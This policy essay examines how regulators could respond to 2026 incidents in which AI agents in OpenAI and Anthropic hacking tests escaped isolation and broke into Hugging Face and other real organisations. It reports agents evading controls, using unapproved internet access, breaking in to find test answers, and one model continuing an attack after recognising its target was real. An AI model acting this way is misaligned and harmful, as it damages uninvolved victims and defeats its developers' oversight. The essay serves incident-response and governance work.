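In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left a security test and broken into other organisations' computers. An online-harm regulator normally learns of a case from a post or a victim. Here there was no post to remove, and most of the victims did not know about the break-ins.

### What the companies disclosed

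OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing how well their models could hack. Developers run such tests with some safeguards switched off, to find out the worst a model can do. OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, while Anthropic's used an internet connection that should have been closed.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to find the answers to test problems they could not solve. They obtained some private data and also used a few accounts on other services. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

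Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told the models that they had no internet access, so they mostly assumed that real computers were part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, a model accessed several hundred rows of a company's data and continued its attack after recognising that the company was real. In a different incident, a newer model stopped once it realised that its target was real.

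| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents takes place |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI investigates an outage, makes repairs and resumes testing; agents get out again |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has broken in |
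| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and a day later it makes the link to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public, having told Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records, halts its hacking tests and finds all three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic contacts the three organisations and Irregular, the firm whose test environment it was using |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |

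Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and was containing it before it heard from OpenAI. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July.

The early signs at OpenAI became public only in August, when the company published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The managers who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance, so they treated the outage as an ordinary security problem.

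OpenAI locked away the research model mainly responsible, delayed some training and tightened its isolation and monitoring. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. Anthropic promised closer monitoring of its tests and was arranging a review by METR.

### Europe's questions and the research exemption

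The European Commission sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says the Commission's AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

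It is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Euronews raised the question in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about the Act's scope. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The case for exemption is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release. If a developer's duties under the Act begin when it puts a model on the market, OpenAI had no such duties for this model.

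Bloomberg's sources made the opposing argument that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this some support, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its use. A court may have to decide which provision prevails. The companies could also point out that the break-ins happened before 2 August, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, although the duties had already applied for a year.

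Whatever the legal answer, the exemption fits these events poorly. It lets laboratories experiment freely while the risk stays inside the laboratory, but here the risk reached outsiders who had not agreed to it. A better rule would exempt the experiment only until a model enters someone else's system.

### What California's law required

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, and none clearly fits these cases. Nobody stole a model's weights, and neither company reported a death, an injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, but the wording that Sidhu and colleagues set out excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour".

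Anthropic probably had no duty to report, because its models were not trying to deceive it. OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Its agents evaded controls and used unapproved channels, but evading a control is not always deception. The exclusion for evaluations might not have helped OpenAI, because the company designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would subvert its own network.

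The deadline is uncertain too, because the 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). If OpenAI discovered the incident in late May, when its team saw the agents' messages, a report was due by about mid-June. If it discovered the incident through the July alert, the report was due by 3 August.

Outsiders cannot check whether either company filed a report, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests and the state's first summary of them will not come until 2027 (CalMatters, 2025). Both companies told the public much faster than the law would have required them to tell the state. OpenAI did so two days after the alert, and Anthropic did so seven days after it began its search.

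A more relevant part of SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, as the law firm O'Melveny notes. These assessments could show the state that a developer's tests are risky, but they are not alerts that something has gone wrong.

A bill in the US Congress has the same gap. Its sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of why it was needed. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It would probably not have required OpenAI to report the incident. The draft was dated 13 July, before the break-in became public, which may explain the gap.

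### How the online-harm methods perform

| Task | An online-harm regulator's method | How it performs here |
|---|---|---|
| Getting reports | Take complaints from people harmed | Needs change, because the developer may be the only witness |
| Triage | Put certain kinds of material first | Works, if the list includes agents outside their developer's control |
| Stopping the harm | Ask the company, then order it | Works, but the most useful order would prevent an early restart |
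| Urgency | Start a deadline when a notice arrives | Needs change, because the developer must act before any notice |
| Borders | Pass the case to a partner abroad | Works, because nearly every country bans hacking |
| Investigation | Demand answers and records | Works, with technical staff and more secrecy |
| Telling the victims | None, because they usually report the harm themselves | No counterpart |

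**Reports.** Public sources could not have given any warning of the break-ins. The entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), is dated 30 July, the day Anthropic published its account. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) appeared a day later. By then at least one of the break-ins was about three months old.

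An inspector with access to Anthropic's records could easily have missed them as well. The company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system. Suppose that an inspector had read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^6 ≈ 4%

For a 95% chance, the inspector would have had to read about 55,000. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days because it searched everything. The law should therefore require developers to search all their test records continuously. An inspector could test the search by planting a few fake break-outs in the records and seeing whether the developer finds them.

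To its credit, Anthropic disclosed break-ins nobody else had noticed. But two disclosures in ten days of intense public attention are weak evidence of what a developer would do when fewer people are watching. Anthropic urged other laboratories to search their records too, but without a duty to report, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that stays silent found nothing or never looked.

**Triage.** Ranking cases by the number of complaints would have put this one last. eSafety receives thousands of complaints a month, while the July break-in produced one public notice, from Hugging Face. The known harm was also modest. The case mattered because it showed that agents could break into well-run companies without anyone telling them to. Under the criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested, a developer's loss of control leads to immediate escalation regardless of the harm so far, which seems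 right.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI only began stopping the test runs on 19 July. A responder with an emergency contact at each large developer could have phoned them all on the first day and asked whether they were running hacking tests. The calls would have taken an afternoon and might have ended the tests three days sooner.

**Stopping.** Both companies halted their tests without being ordered to. OpenAI's earlier repair is more worrying, because agents got back onto the internet the same day the company finished it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing an AI system from removing the threat it poses, and warns that lifting containment too soon recreates the original danger. Something like that happened on a small scale in July. A responder should be able to order a company to keep its tests stopped until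 an independent engineer has checked the repair. eSafety's removal notices offer no model for this, because they are complete once the material is removed.

**Urgency.** The agents went from finding a few exposed passwords and keys to having wide access at Hugging Face in about two days. No agency could have learned of the problem, drafted an order and served it in that time, so only a duty on the developer to stop at once could have worked.

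**Victims.** Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and contacted the organisations on the Monday. A company needs to change copied passwords at once, even on a Saturday, so a 24-hour limit for telling victims would be reasonable, although Anthropic's response was quick by most standards. Anthropic may also need to tell others besides the three organisations, because a malicious program that one model published ran on 15 outside systems before the site hosting it took it down. The responder could help when a developer cannot find the right person to contact, as with Anthropic's third organisation.

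The harder problem across borders is telling other countries about an incident, since free speech is not at issue here. In October, the Commission was still asking whether the break-ins had affected anyone in Europe. Sharing developers' reports with other countries would help only if some law required developers to report.

### Details that are dangerous to publish

A full account of a break-in can show attackers how to carry out another one. It can also embarrass the victims or reveal their weaknesses to other attackers. OpenAI told the makers of the faulty software about the flaws its agents had found. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted test record and held back the other records to protect the organisations involved.

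Secrecy can keep other incidents from being discovered, though, and this case is unusually good evidence of that. Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had published. If OpenAI had sent a confidential report to California and told nobody else, Anthropic might not have looked, and three organisations might still not know that a model had been inside their systems.

To start its search, Anthropic needed to know that agents had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed, but not how they had done it. A responder could therefore send every large developer a short warning on the first day, without technical detail, and give the makers of the faulty software and the victims whatever they need for repairs. The public should get the fuller account once the repairs are finished.

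Security specialists will often want more information, and sooner. Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI to publish its side after Hugging Face released a 23-page report in late July. The specialists had good reason to want it, because other companies have to defend themselves against the same abilities. But early accounts contain mistakes. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) lists several corrections that Hugging Face made to its report, including to how long the intrusion lasted and what part outside companies played. A first warning should say that it is provisional, and the responder should keep each version so that investigators can see what changed.

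### Three rival models

Computer emergency response teams offer confidential technical help. The first opened in the United States in 1988, after a student's experimental program spread out of control across the early internet. An organisation under attack can call such a team without admitting wrongdoing. The team can also tell a software company about a flaw privately and give it time to fix the flaw before publishing the details. Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic contacted could have used such a team. But most of these teams cannot order a company to do anything, and they would not normally ask whether a developer should have been running the test.

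The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require notice before anyone has confirmed the harm. A government assessing an outbreak answers four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

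If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours, even if it does not know the cause and nobody has died. Under a similar test for AI, a company could ask whether a model's behaviour was unexpected and whether it could affect systems outside the company. OpenAI would have answered yes to both in late May, about eight weeks before it told the public. The rule would have helped only if the team that saw the messages had known to ask the questions.

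The WHO can also follow up unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them, much as a responder could have phoned developers after Hugging Face's announcement. But the regulations bind governments, not laboratories, and carry no fines. A country that is worried about tourism can be slow to report, and a developer might be slow for similar reasons.

Financial rules offer a way to group related incidents. Under a rule like the EU's DORA, Anthropic's six runs would count as one case about a badly isolated test environment instead of several small intrusions. But DORA groups incidents only within a single firm. In July, the more important connection was between incidents at two competitors, and Anthropic made it by reading OpenAI's announcement. A responder that received reports from every developer could make such connections routinely.

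### Are online-harm regulators the wrong model?

One could conclude that a government should copy these three systems rather than eSafety, because online-harm regulators deal with many small, visible wrongs, whereas a runaway agent is a rare technical event that hardly anyone sees. A government that copied eSafety too closely might hire 40 complaint handlers and receive no complaints.

The objection is correct about detecting and reporting these incidents. The public could not have reported them, so a good complaint form would not have helped.

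It is much weaker once a developer refuses to cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their tests and published what they had found. Suppose a foreign developer denied that the agents were its own and kept the tests running. An emergency response team could offer advice, and under the WHO's approach, the response would be a request to a government. Financial supervisors have strong powers, but usually over firms that need their permission to operate, and few countries license AI developers. If a country introduced such licences, financial supervision would probably become the better model.

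Until then, a government would be in much the same position as eSafety and Ofcom when they deal with X. It would have to demand information from a company based abroad, give it a chance to answer and go to court if it refused. The Commission began with written questions, as Ofcom usually does.

The Baumgarten case is also relevant, because a responder's first step in an emergency would be to call a developer and ask it to halt a test. Online-harm regulators have learned more about the difference between a request and an order than emergency response teams have, because those teams rarely give orders.

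A responder will also have to deal with chatbots that harm their users and tools that make fake nudes, sometimes from the same developers as the AI agents. Separate agencies for those cases and for AI agents would be wasteful, since each would need its own lawyers and its own contacts at OpenAI. One agency could hold the legal powers and take both kinds of reports, while the country's emergency response team supplied the technical help.

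### Playbooks and exercises so far

A playbook is a written plan that sets out who does what in a particular kind of incident. Gekker and colleagues describe current practice for AI as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and say that cases of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions fall largely outside existing plans. They propose different guidance for developers, for companies that use AI and for organisations that AI attacks. The experts they consulted ranked playbooks third among the most cost-effective ways to improve AI security.

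Three employees of Irregular, Anthropic's partner in the tests that went wrong, helped write the paper. It discloses that Irregular could profit from some of the paper's recommendations. The firm's experience is useful, but someone independent should decide what the playbook requires of testing companies.

Developers' incident plans lacked detail before the summer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had promised to develop incident procedures and run exercises, but had not mentioned sharing information with outsiders during an incident. In July Anthropic did more than it had promised. A plan should still settle beforehand whether to share information, because the next person to decide may be more cautious.

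Gruetzemacher covers the most severe cases, where regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly or impossible. He recommends automatic cut-offs for accidents and planned steps of increasing severity for a system that resists. But he leaves out detection and verification, which were the hardest parts of the 2026 incidents.

Governments are not much further along. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in emergency response and in cross-border exercises. Some countries may have confidential plans that the assessment would miss.

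The summer's events would make a good first exercise. The organisers could give the responder the notice that Hugging Face published on 16 July, hide the source of the attack, and time how long the responder takes to find the right engineer and stop the tests. In the real case, three days passed before OpenAI began stopping them, so the responder would have to be faster than that to add anything. A second, harder round would replace the victim's notice with a junior employee at a developer who has seen some odd messages between agents and does not know whom to tell.
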